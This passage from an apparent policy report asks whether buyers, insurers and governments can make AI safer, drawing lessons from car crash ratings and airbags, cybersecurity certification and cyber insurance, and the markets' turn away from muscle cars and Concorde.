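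Users know little about the risks of AI capability. They notice within minutes that GPT-5 sounds colder than GPT-4o, but they cannot judge how much a model would help someone attack a hospital's computers. Campaigns therefore tend to focus on visible issues, such as a military contract or a chatbot on a child's laptop. Even professional buyers seldom ask for model cards.

A person whom the government watches with AI has no subscription to cancel. A subscriber gets the full benefit of using a better model but bears only a tiny part of the danger it poses to society. A subscriber who cancels loses that benefit and barely reduces the danger, unless millions of others cancel too.

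### When limits have held

Schools partly solve this problem because an elected board or mayor chooses for hundreds of thousands of students at once. Parents who never use the software can vote and speak at public meetings. In New York and Los Angeles, they turned a worry about other people's products into a purchasing rule, which no single family could have done.

Even so, both districts have abandoned a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if officials try to loosen the rules again, because parents' and teachers' groups now campaign on the issue. New York's advisers will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

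Enforcement may matter as much as support. Los Angeles can block a website on its own laptops, but neither it nor New York can see what a student does on a phone at home. New York has announced no clear way to enforce its rule in classrooms and has little data on how much AI its schools were using. It has more control over purchases, since principals need extra approval even for software that costs less than $25,000.

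Publicity can help a campaign that has no such control. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies were more likely to concede to those that drew more press coverage. OpenAI's quick reversal over GPT-4o fits that finding. The reversal was also cheap, because the company still had the model and could charge for it. Agreeing to a demand to delay a more capable model would cost a developer far more, and customers who wanted that model would oppose the demand.

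## Crash ratings, insurers and fleet buyers in car safety

Car buyers once had much the same difficulty as chatbot users, because nobody can tell in a showroom how a car will hold up in a crash. In the United States, the federal government and car insurers tested cars and published the results, and federal agencies bought cars with airbags before most private buyers wanted them. Cars became much safer. These efforts added safeguards but did not limit how fast or powerful a car could be.

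### Ratings that buyers could compare

Federal safety standards have set a minimum for every new car since 1968. In the late 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, also began publishing crash-test results. Its test simulated a head-on crash between two identical cars, and buyers could use the results to compare models that all met the legal minimum. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbags, dates these ratings to 1979.

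The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that car insurers fund, added its own ratings in 1995. It chose its tests by studying which crashes still killed people, and scored each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, by IIHS staff Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), estimates that carmakers' responses to these tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024.

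Estimates of the effect of crash ratings are uncertain because carmakers were also responding to new standards. In a 2024 review, NHTSA credited its ratings with saving lives only in their first few years and attributed later gains to particular technologies, such as airbags.

### How airbags reached ordinary cars

General Motors sold barely 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and did little to promote them. A later federal rule would have required "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. In 1981 Raymond Peck, NHTSA's head under President Reagan, withdrew the rule. He argued that carmakers would meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that drivers could unhook, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. The Supreme Court overturned his decision in 1983.

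Peck did want airbags, and he used a government purchase to get them. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, agreed to buy 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag for the government's fleet. According to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), NHTSA paid the extra cost of about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million in all. When the cars were delivered in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said that government could "use its purchasing power to promote advances in safety" (Dole (1985), in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

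The order was only about one in 2,000 of the cars Americans bought each year, but it kept an airbag in production while suppliers were losing their contracts. It also produced some evidence. By March 1989, the airbags in federal Tempos had inflated in 126 crashes without a severe injury (Roberts, *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, 1989), though GAO had warned from the start that the fleet was too small to prove that airbags saved lives. In 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more cars for $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*, 1987).

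Private buyers were slow to follow. Ford offered the airbag on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz for $815, and IIHS expected Ford to sell about 17,500 in 1986. By May 1987 Ford had sold 1,453. In a federal survey, only a third of people said they would pay as much for airbags as for a car stereo, roughly the price the government expected for airbags. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers were richer, had little trouble selling its version.

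Dole's rule of July 1984 required carmakers to fit passive restraints whether or not buyers wanted them. The requirement covered 10% of each company's new cars from September 1986 and rose in steps to all of them from September 1989. The rule would lapse if states covering two thirds of the population passed strict enough seat-belt laws, but too few did. Companies could use passive belts or airbags, with extra credit for airbags. In 1987 the government agreed to a request from Ford, supported by IIHS, to count cars with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt as fully compliant until September 1993.

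| Model year | What federal law required | Cars with a driver's airbag |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Belts or airbags that work automatically, in 40% of new cars | More than 500,000 |
| 1990 | The same, in all new cars | 2.3 million, or 27% of new cars |
| 1994 | The same | 91% of models |
| 1995 | The same | Almost all new cars |

Most carmakers met the rule with belts at first, then switched to airbags faster than the law required. News stories probably contributed more to the switch than prices did. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash.

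Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, conclude that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were increasingly willing to pay for them as they learned from the media and friends how well airbags worked. On this view, the market worked efficiently, and the case casts doubt on the value of safety regulation.

Albaum replies that this ignores the 1980s, when the government kept airbags from being abandoned and gave carmakers a reason to offer them. Albaum, who was an insurance executive and sat on IIHS's board, admits he is not neutral. But the Tempo's sales support him, since they show how few people would pay for an airbag before the rule took effect.

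European countries never required airbags, yet by 1995 forecasters expected 40–50% of new cars there to have a driver's airbag. European demand grew after magazines reported that airbags were saving lives, and Albaum credits the American experience for that growth. Buyer demand can therefore spread a proven safety device without a mandate, but the European case does not show that buyers would have paid for the work of establishing that airbags were effective.

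The fleet order, the 1984 rule and consumer demand seem to have contributed in different ways. The order helped airbag technology survive, the rule made every carmaker install either airbags or automatic belts, and buyers then chose airbags. A 1991 law required airbags for the driver and front passenger in nearly all cars built from September 1996. It came too late to make much difference to driver airbags, but it may have sped up the adoption of passenger airbags, which were in 63% of models in 1994 and 90% of new cars in 1995.

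Demand for airbags also grew rapidly before the first statistical studies of driver airbags appeared in October 1991. NHTSA had expected airbags alone to cut front-seat deaths by 20–40%, but by 2001 it estimated the reduction for drivers at 14%. Until about 1997, passenger airbags were estimated to have killed more children under 13 than they saved.

Drivers may have offset some of the benefit by driving faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, suggest this as the reason they found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Their finding is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's figure for deaths. If it is right, a safeguard can lead people to use more of a machine's capability, much as cheap checks let the wholesaler's AI agent settle refunds alone.

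### The small-overlap crash test

By 2012 nearly every car did well in IIHS's original front test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the serious ones involved only the car's front corner, as when it clips a tree or pole. These crashes miss the main beams that absorb the force, so more of that force reaches the people inside.

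The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began a test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. The rating depends on how far the car's structure is pushed into the space where people sit, the forces measured in a dummy, and how well the belt and airbag control the dummy's movement.

Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested scored good or acceptable, and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4, were rated poor (Insurance Journal, 2012). IIHS then limited its new top award to cars that scored good or acceptable in this test and good in the older ones. Only 13 models qualified at first, according to IIHS.

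*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight car models before and after redesign. Every carmaker had strengthened the passenger compartment. Some had also added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways away from it, and a few had changed the structure around the fender to absorb energy. Intrusion fell by between 6 and 45 centimetres. But a stiffer car stops more abruptly, and a car that glances off the barrier throws the dummy sideways. In three of the models, the belts and airbags did not compensate for these effects, and the risk of injury rose.

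IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of cars scored good and 40% scored poor when the small overlap test began, and that virtually every car scored good by 2023. The study behind that announcement, Teoh and Monfort's *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (2023), compared drivers in real frontal crashes. After adjusting for age, sex, vehicle weight and other factors, it found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction is probably larger in small-overlap crashes alone, but federal data do not identify those crashes.

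To turn such differences into lives saved, Schumacher and colleagues use the formula

lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G),

where F is the number of deaths in a year, E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars, G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. If 1,000 people die in a year, E is 20% and the good-rated share has risen from 10% to 60%, the test saved about 114 lives that year.

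The estimate for the driver-side test is 3,592 lives saved. It uses an E of 20% for belted occupants and 25% for unbelted ones, and does not adjust for drivers' age or the weight of the car. With an E of 12%, the example above gives 65 lives instead of 114, so the true total could be much lower. The formula also assumes that cars would not have improved without the test.

### Strengthening only the side that IIHS tested

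IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all scored good on the driver's side. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. The Toyota RAV4 did worst, with its door coming open and intrusion reaching 13 inches more than on the driver's side. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

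Two of the SUVs had visibly different structures on the driver and passenger sides. Others looked symmetrical but performed differently on each side, so a buyer could not have found the weakness even by taking off the bumper. IIHS accepted some responsibility because it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly.

The lopsided cars are also the best evidence that the test itself changed designs. A carmaker responding to general demand for safety, or to accident records, would have had little reason to protect one front seat and neglect the other. The RAV4 did about equally well on both sides in the older 40% overlap test. IIHS explains that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, whereas nobody else ran a small-overlap test.

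IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award from the 2018 model year (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). None of the first midsize cars IIHS rated had a poor or marginal structure on that side (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). IIHS had also considered choosing at random which side to test, as it already did in its roof-strength tests (Mays, *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*). That would have given carmakers a reason to strengthen both sides from the start.

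### The braking commitment

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of their cars and light trucks by the production year ending in August 2023. The system stops or slows a car when the driver fails to react. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that 10 companies had already met the target, while five had fitted the system to fewer than half of their vehicles.

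*Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (IIHS, 2023) reports that all 20 automakers met the deadline. In the final year, General Motors raised the share of its light-duty vehicles with autobrake from 73% to 98%, and Porsche from 70% to 96%. IIHS expected the commitment to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

The promise was easier to keep than it sounds, because a system qualified if it slowed a car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The carmakers reported their own figures. They had until the production year starting in September 2025 to fit the system to heavier pickups and vans, and in 2023 General Motors had fitted it to only 6% of its vehicles in that class.

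In 2023 federal regulators at NHTSA went further and proposed requiring cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph and to stop for pedestrians. The final rule makes automatic braking with pedestrian detection standard by September 2029 and should save at least 360 lives a year, according to NHTSA's *Safety Advocates Voice Support for Biden Administration's New Car Safety Rule*.

In May 2025 the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, included the braking rule in a list of regulations it wanted the government to relax. Federal agencies were still looking for ways to reduce the industry's obligations in 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Carmakers had installed a basic safeguard six years before the law would require it, but their association objected to the stricter version.

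The braking commitment is weaker evidence of buyer pressure than the small-overlap test. IIHS rewarded braking systems in its ratings, but NHTSA helped arrange the commitment and could have written a rule if the companies had refused.

### What AI buyers have and lack

Buyers cared about crash ratings mainly because they and their families ride in the car. A company that deploys AI also bears some losses itself, such as the refunds that the wholesaler's agent pays by mistake. But the harm falls on other people when its software wrongly rejects a job applicant or causes a public disaster. Car safety had a similar gap, because the 2016 commitment covered braking for other vehicles but not for pedestrians. IIHS later made pedestrian detection a condition of its awards, and NHTSA included it in the federal rule.

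Car buyers also had a simple public safety score that they could compare across models. AI buyers can compare capability using the benchmark scores that developers advertise, but for safety they seldom ask even for a model card. The insurer AIUC uses audits to decide who gets a policy, which gives buyers less to compare than a rating of every model on sale would.

Testers can check crash ratings against deaths because the government records every fatal crash on public roads. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, and until something like it exists, nobody can easily check whether a model with a better safety score causes less harm.

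AI also changes too fast for ratings of this kind. IIHS's poor rating for the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. A frontier model loses half its share of marketplace revenue within twelve weeks, so the results of a three-month test would arrive after many buyers had switched to another model. Developers could also train a model to do well on a published test and neglect everything else, as carmakers neglected the passenger's side. GSA's draft clause would have kept its tests secret, which would serve the same purpose as IIHS's random choice of side.

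Even a good AI safety rating might not restrain capability. IIHS runs its front tests at 40 mph whether a car can reach 100 mph or 180, and its *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* shows that good ratings do little to reduce the danger of powerful engines. Insurers have handled engine power separately, through surcharges. An AI rating that gave every model the same fixed tasks would likewise encourage safeguards on those tasks but reveal little about what a stronger model could do beyond them.

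The insurers' role may be the hardest part to copy in AI. Car insurers have given IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, about $600 million over the years. Sharing the cost avoided the problem in the earlier example, where none of the 30 banks would pay for a test alone. AI insurers mostly test their own customers' systems and have little claims data to share.

Car insurers did not always use good safety data in their prices. In the late 1980s many gave the same discount for automatic belts as for airbags, although IIHS had strong evidence that drivers were unhooking detachable belts. The insurers' shared laboratory seems to have influenced car design more than their premiums did, which suggests that AI insurers might achieve more by jointly funding public tests than by each adjusting its own prices.

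## Security requirements in software contracts and cyber insurance

Software resembles AI more closely than cars do, because a vendor can change it overnight, the buyer cannot inspect how it works, and a break-in at one company often harms that company's customers. For about twenty years, governments and insurers have tried to make organisations that run software safer, mostly by asking them to follow a list of security practices. The results have depended heavily on whether anyone checked that the organisations followed them.

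### Cyber Essentials in Britain

In 2014 the British government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that use firewalls, set up their devices securely, install security updates promptly, limit who can reach which data, and protect themselves against malicious software. For the basic certificate, an outside body reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. For the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

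The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme's designers had one kind of attacker in mind, somebody on the internet using publicly known tools. Advisers suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to five because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to join.

Since October 2014, central government has required a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts, such as those that involve personal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* notes that the certificate is voluntary for other organisations. In the year to March 2025, the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Cyber Essentials Plus certificates. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so the basic certificates would cover fewer than 3% of them.

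The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page reports that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims than other organisations. In the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister presents this figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

The figure is weaker evidence than that, because organisations choose whether to certify, and those that do were probably more careful already. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 6% chance, and certification has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, 1.5% of certified firms will claim, against 5% of the rest. Certification would then appear to cut claims by 70%. With the same mix of firms, a measured gap of 92% would mean that certification really cut claims by about 73%, so the scheme could still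 be preventing many claims.

Free insurance may widen the gap. According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, a British organisation with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of free cyber cover if it certifies all its operations. Some of these firms would never have bought a policy, perhaps because they have little to lose online, whereas firms that pay for one may expect to need it. The government's page doesn't explain how the 92% was calculated, so it is unclear whether the comparison includes the free policies.

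The effect of certification is easier to judge when a buyer requires it of suppliers, because the certified firms are less likely to be just the ones that were already careful. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a private buyer that asked 2,800 partner firms to obtain the Plus certificate and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. But there was no comparison group, and the buyer may have tightened other rules at the same time.

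Cyber Essentials doesn't limit how powerful a program a certified firm can buy, but its rule on setting up devices requires firms to remove or switch off functions they don't need. Software may therefore do less on a certified network than it could. An AI deployer makes a similar choice when it buys a capable model but does not connect it to the payment system.

### Why self-assessment failed at the Pentagon

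American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the federal standards agency. Contractors score themselves, starting from 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most requirements they have not met. The lowest possible score is −203. For years the Pentagon mostly accepted these scores without checking them.

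The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found weaknesses at nine contractors, including weak passwords, known flaws left unfixed, and gaps in multi-factor authentication. According to Inside Defense, the military services and agencies that hired the contractors had no process for checking the contractors' security. The Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reports that five audits had found inconsistent compliance.

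MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company left the old score in the Pentagon's records until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes the settlement, in which the company admitted these facts. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement.

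Financial incentives explain much of why contractors overstate their security. Suppose a company can save $500,000 by claiming controls it does not have, and would pay $4.6 million if the government found out. The false claim is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below about 11%. By October 2024 government assessors had examined 357 organisations, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). That equals about 4% of the 8,350 medium and large companies that the department thought needed an outside assessment. Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, but a contractor cannot easily predict by how much.

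Contractors can also make honest mistakes in their scores. In a survey of 302 contractors by the consultancy CyberSheath (MeriTalk, 2026), the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but only 65% of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident in it, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Confidence may have fallen because companies found more problems while preparing for an outside assessment.

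### Certification and its suspension

In 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would stop relying on contractors' own word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. Its new programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), kept those requirements and added checks. A company cannot win a contract without a passing result at the level the contract requires, and the rule extends to subcontractors that handle the same information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the Pentagon simplified the programme in 2024 after complaints about its complexity.

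| Level | Requirements | Who would check under the 2024 rule | Who checks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic requirements, for contract information not meant for the public | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | All 110 requirements, for sensitive unclassified information | The contractor or an independent assessor, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
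| 3 | The 110, plus protections against advanced attackers | Government assessors | Suspended |

The Pentagon expected 135 independent assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. ExecutiveGov reports that 92 assessment organisations were authorised in December 2025. If that number did not grow, each would have to complete an average of about 48 assessments in the fourth year, nearly one a week. Audits of AI developers could run into a shortage of assessors sooner, since fewer people know how to examine a frontier model than how to check a company's security controls.

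The first phase of CMMC, which required only self-assessments, began in November 2025. Independent assessments were due to start on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them on 13 July. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argues that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay new capabilities for troops. It lists "speed to capability" among the aims of the review that followed. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $7 billion in costs for small businesses.

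In this case the buyer dropped a safeguard because the safeguard reduced its choice of new technology. A hospital or bank that requires audits of AI vendors could face the same pressure if the vendor with the best model refuses to be audited.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its review and more than half favoured the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also thinks the assessments measured the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment records one moment. A contractor could pass in March and leave a server unprotected in June. She added that CMMC protected data but ignored the machinery on contractors' production lines.

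Assessors asked how the Pentagon would show that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it still had to work this out. For now it relies on self-assessments and a few government inspections, much like the system it set out to replace in 2019. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short-term and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

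### The promise that software makers had to sign

Cyber Essentials and CMMC cover how an organisation runs its computers. The US government also tried to influence how vendors write software. In 2020 federal agencies discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021, and in 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to get written promises of secure development from the makers of the software they used.

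A common attestation form followed in March 2024. A software maker had to sign that it built its product in a protected environment, tracked outside components and checked for vulnerabilities before release. If it could not sign, an agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A vendor with poor security practices could therefore have lost its federal sales, even if its software was good.

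OMB cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026, criticizing "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies may still use the form, but Morrison Foerster expects the lack of a common process to create more uncertainty for vendors (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). The common form had existed for less than two years, which left little time to measure any effect on the software.

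Steve Lipner, who runs SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, disputes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the promise was a heavy burden. He argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. His main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's guidance. If he is right, the rule added little work for good vendors but also changed little about how they worked. It would have put pressure on vendors without such a programme, which had the same temptation as MORSECORP to sign anyway.

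### Cyber insurers after ransomware

Insurers have sold cover for computer break-ins since the late 1990s. By the 2010s many were removing such losses from ordinary policies, as some now do with AI, so a company that wanted cover had to buy a separate cyber policy. Insurers usually sent applicants a questionnaire to help price these policies. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined insurers' filings with American state regulators and found that pricing ranged from very simple charges to formulas that took account of the customer's security.

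Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, made that approach expensive. The ratings agency Fitch calculated that claims and legal costs on standalone American cyber policies took 73% of premiums in 2020, against an average of 42% over the five years before. Insurers raised prices, and the broker Marsh reported that American customers paid 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier.

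Insurers also became more selective. Sophos (2023) describes companies that needed stronger security than before to qualify for cover. *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* (Sophos, 2024) lists multi-factor authentication as a common condition for buying a policy and reports that good defences can earn lower premiums and higher limits. Sophos sells security products and gains when insurers ask for them, but the multi-factor authentication condition is well known, and one insurer went to court over it.

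In July 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The company had stated on its insurance application that it used multi-factor authentication for staff with special access to its systems. After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers found that this protection covered only the firewall. They agreed to cancel the policy, which left the manufacturer to bear its own losses. The application did not prevent the attack, because Travelers learned that the statement was false only when it investigated the claim.

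Insurers have some evidence about which controls work. Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared customers' questionnaire answers with their claims in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Companies that hardened their systems, by removing unneeded functions and insecure settings, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Companies with multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and only if it covered all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. The control that insurers demanded most visibly was therefore not the one most strongly linked to fewer claims. As with Cyber Essentials, companies that hardened their systems may also have taken other precautions, so the fivefold difference probably overstates the effect of hardening alone.

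Academic critics think insurers could do far more with such evidence. Woods and Moore (2020) conclude in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* that market forces limit how far insurers improve security. An insurer that asks hard questions can lose customers to one that asks fewer, which is also why Schwarcz and Wolff expect little from AI insurers. The ransomware years suggest an exception, because heavy losses hit all the insurers at once and a customer who disliked one insurer's conditions had trouble finding another without them. Insurers lose some of that leverage when competition returns, and cyber premiums began to fall again in 2023.

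Inspecting a small customer can also cost an insurer more than it saves. Suppose a business pays $5,000 a year for a policy, and a $4,000 inspection would cut its yearly chance of a $100,000 claim from 2% to 1%. The inspection would save the insurer $1,000 on average, leaving it $3,000 worse off than if it had trusted the questionnaire. If the claim would be $10 million, the same drop in risk would save $100,000 on average, easily enough to cover an inspection. Some insurers now scan customers' internet-facing systems automatically, which costs little per customer but can't detect who inside the company uses multi-factor authentication.

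The same cost constraint applies to AI. AIUC can afford to retest regularly because its policies can be large, but a cheap policy for a small business with one agent will probably rely on the business's own answers on a form.

### What changed, and where

The clearest change is in how software buyers secure their own networks. Insurers made multi-factor authentication a normal condition of cover, and defence contractors' average security scores rose as certification approached, though the contractors scored themselves.

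Cloud providers changed too, because a provider that passed one security assessment could show the result to every customer, and the customers could share the cost. A defence contractor that keeps sensitive military information in a cloud service must choose a provider that meets the "Moderate" standard of FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud security, or its equivalent. Many federal agencies and contractors use AI models through these same clouds. The assessment covers the service's security, so it helps protect their data but reveals little about whether a model gives dangerous advice or exceeds its instructions.

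There is much less evidence that buyers changed how software is designed. The one federal rule aimed directly at software design lapsed before anyone could measure much of its effect. Some of the most useful changes came from vendors' own decisions. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet because criminals often used them to break in. None of the rules described here required the change, and it protected anyone who kept the new setting, with or without a certificate or insurance.

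The rules in this market concern the defences around software, and none of them limits what the software can do. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements may still write any program it likes. The rules mostly place the cost of the defences on the potential victims of an attack.

That matters for AI because people who use a capable model to break into companies are rarely the customers these rules affect. Davies said that frontier models make contractors' defences more urgent, since attacks now come faster and on a larger scale. If attacks become more expensive, cyber insurers can raise premiums and demand stronger defences from the companies under attack. Some of those companies will buy AI for defence, which would add to demand for capable models.

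## High-powered cars and supersonic airliners: two markets that turned away from performance

Crash ratings and software security rules made products safer without limiting what they could do. In two other markets, buyers rejected performance itself. Between 1968 and 1971, Americans largely stopped buying one of the best-known powerful cars, and in early 1973 the leading American airlines gave up their places in the queue for Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. Insurers contributed to the fall in car sales but had little to do with the airlines' decision.

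### What insurers charged for power

A muscle car was an ordinary mid-sized American car with a very large engine. Pontiac's GTO, launched in 1964, made the type popular, and carmakers competed on power until 1970, when Chevrolet sold a Chevelle with an advertised 450 horsepower. The Henry Ford museum's *1965 Pontiac Tempest LeMans GTO Hardtop* explains that young drivers in powerful cars had more accidents, which raised insurance rates. Hagerty's *1969 Pontiac GTO* dates the insurers' move against muscle cars to 1969.

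Evidence on the size of the surcharges is thin. SlashGear's *Why Most American Automakers Stopped Building Big Block Engines* puts the cost of insuring a 1970 Chevelle SS at about $300 a year, three times the premium for a Toyota Corolla. That figure comes from a recent motoring article, not an insurer's price list. The two cars also differ in much more than power, so only part of the $200 gap is a charge for the engine. Muscle cars cost roughly $3,000 to $3,900, so over five years an extra $200 a year would have added up to between a quarter and a third of the car's price.

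GTO sales fell sharply over the same period.

| Model year | GTOs sold | Change on the year before | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 87,684 | | |
| 1969 | 72,287 | −18% | Insurers raised rates |
| 1970 | 40,149 | −44% | Rates stayed high, and cheap compact cars sold well |
| 1971 | 10,532 | −74% | Pontiac made the engines less powerful |

### How much of the fall was due to insurance

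Fuel prices rose too late to explain the collapse in sales of powerful cars. Sales of the Pontiac GTO had already fallen 88% by 1971. The average price of a gallon of petrol rose from 39 cents in 1973 to 53 cents in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, according to West Coast Shipping's *1970s Muscle Cars* (2026). Higher petrol prices probably helped to stop sales from recovering.

Changes to the engine matter more for 1971. Hagerty's *1971 Pontiac GTO* explains that Pontiac lowered its engines' compression, the degree to which they squeeze fuel and air before burning them, to prepare for unleaded petrol. Lower compression reduces power, and the GTO's 400-cubic-inch engine went from 350 horsepower in 1969 to 300 in 1971. Carmakers were also starting to publish "net" horsepower, measured with the engine's usual equipment attached, which put the 1971 engine at 255. Of the total drop of 95 horsepower,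 50 were a real loss and 45 came from the new way of measuring. Automotive History's *Why Did Muscle Cars Disappear in the 1970s?* argues that the new ratings made the decline look worse than it was.

The best evidence for the effect of insurance therefore comes from the years before 1971. Pontiac lost about 77,000 annual GTO sales between 1968 and 1971, and 62% of that loss came before it cut compression. But insurance was not the only pressure on sales in those years. Hagerty's *1970 Pontiac GTO* blames federal regulations as well as premiums, and notes that the Plymouth Duster, Dodge Dart and Ford Maverick were nearing 150,000 sales while Pontiac had no compact car.

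Sales of the Dodge Charger also fell steeply in 1970, but those of Ford's Torino GT fell only 16%, according to Indie Auto's *Motor Trend gushes about the 1970 Pontiac GTO* (2023). Higher premiums alone are unlikely to explain why the GTO's sales fell almost three times as much as the Torino's, unless far fewer Torinos had the engines that insurers penalised. Some buyers may also have switched to other fast cars, such as the Duster. With its 340-cubic-inch engine, it reached 60 mph in about six seconds, faster than some muscle cars.

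Insurance was probably a major cause of the fall up to 1970, but sales totals cannot separate its effect from that of the fashion for smaller cars. Comparing sales of the same model with large and small engines would be a better test, because the two versions differ only in engine and premium.

Later evidence suggests that insurers had a reason to charge more to cover powerful cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Loss Experience of High Performance and Standard Models* compared high-performance and standard versions of 22 model lines from 1988 to 1990. The high-performance versions cost insurers significantly more in collision and theft claims, but injury claims were no more frequent.

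### Why airlines gave up Concorde

Airlines began taking options on Concorde in June 1963, nearly six years before its first flight. An option held a place in the production line without obliging the airline to buy. By late 1972, sixteen airlines besides Air France and BOAC (later British Airways) had taken options or placed provisional orders for more than 60 aircraft, according to Heritage Concorde's *Concorde orders and options*.

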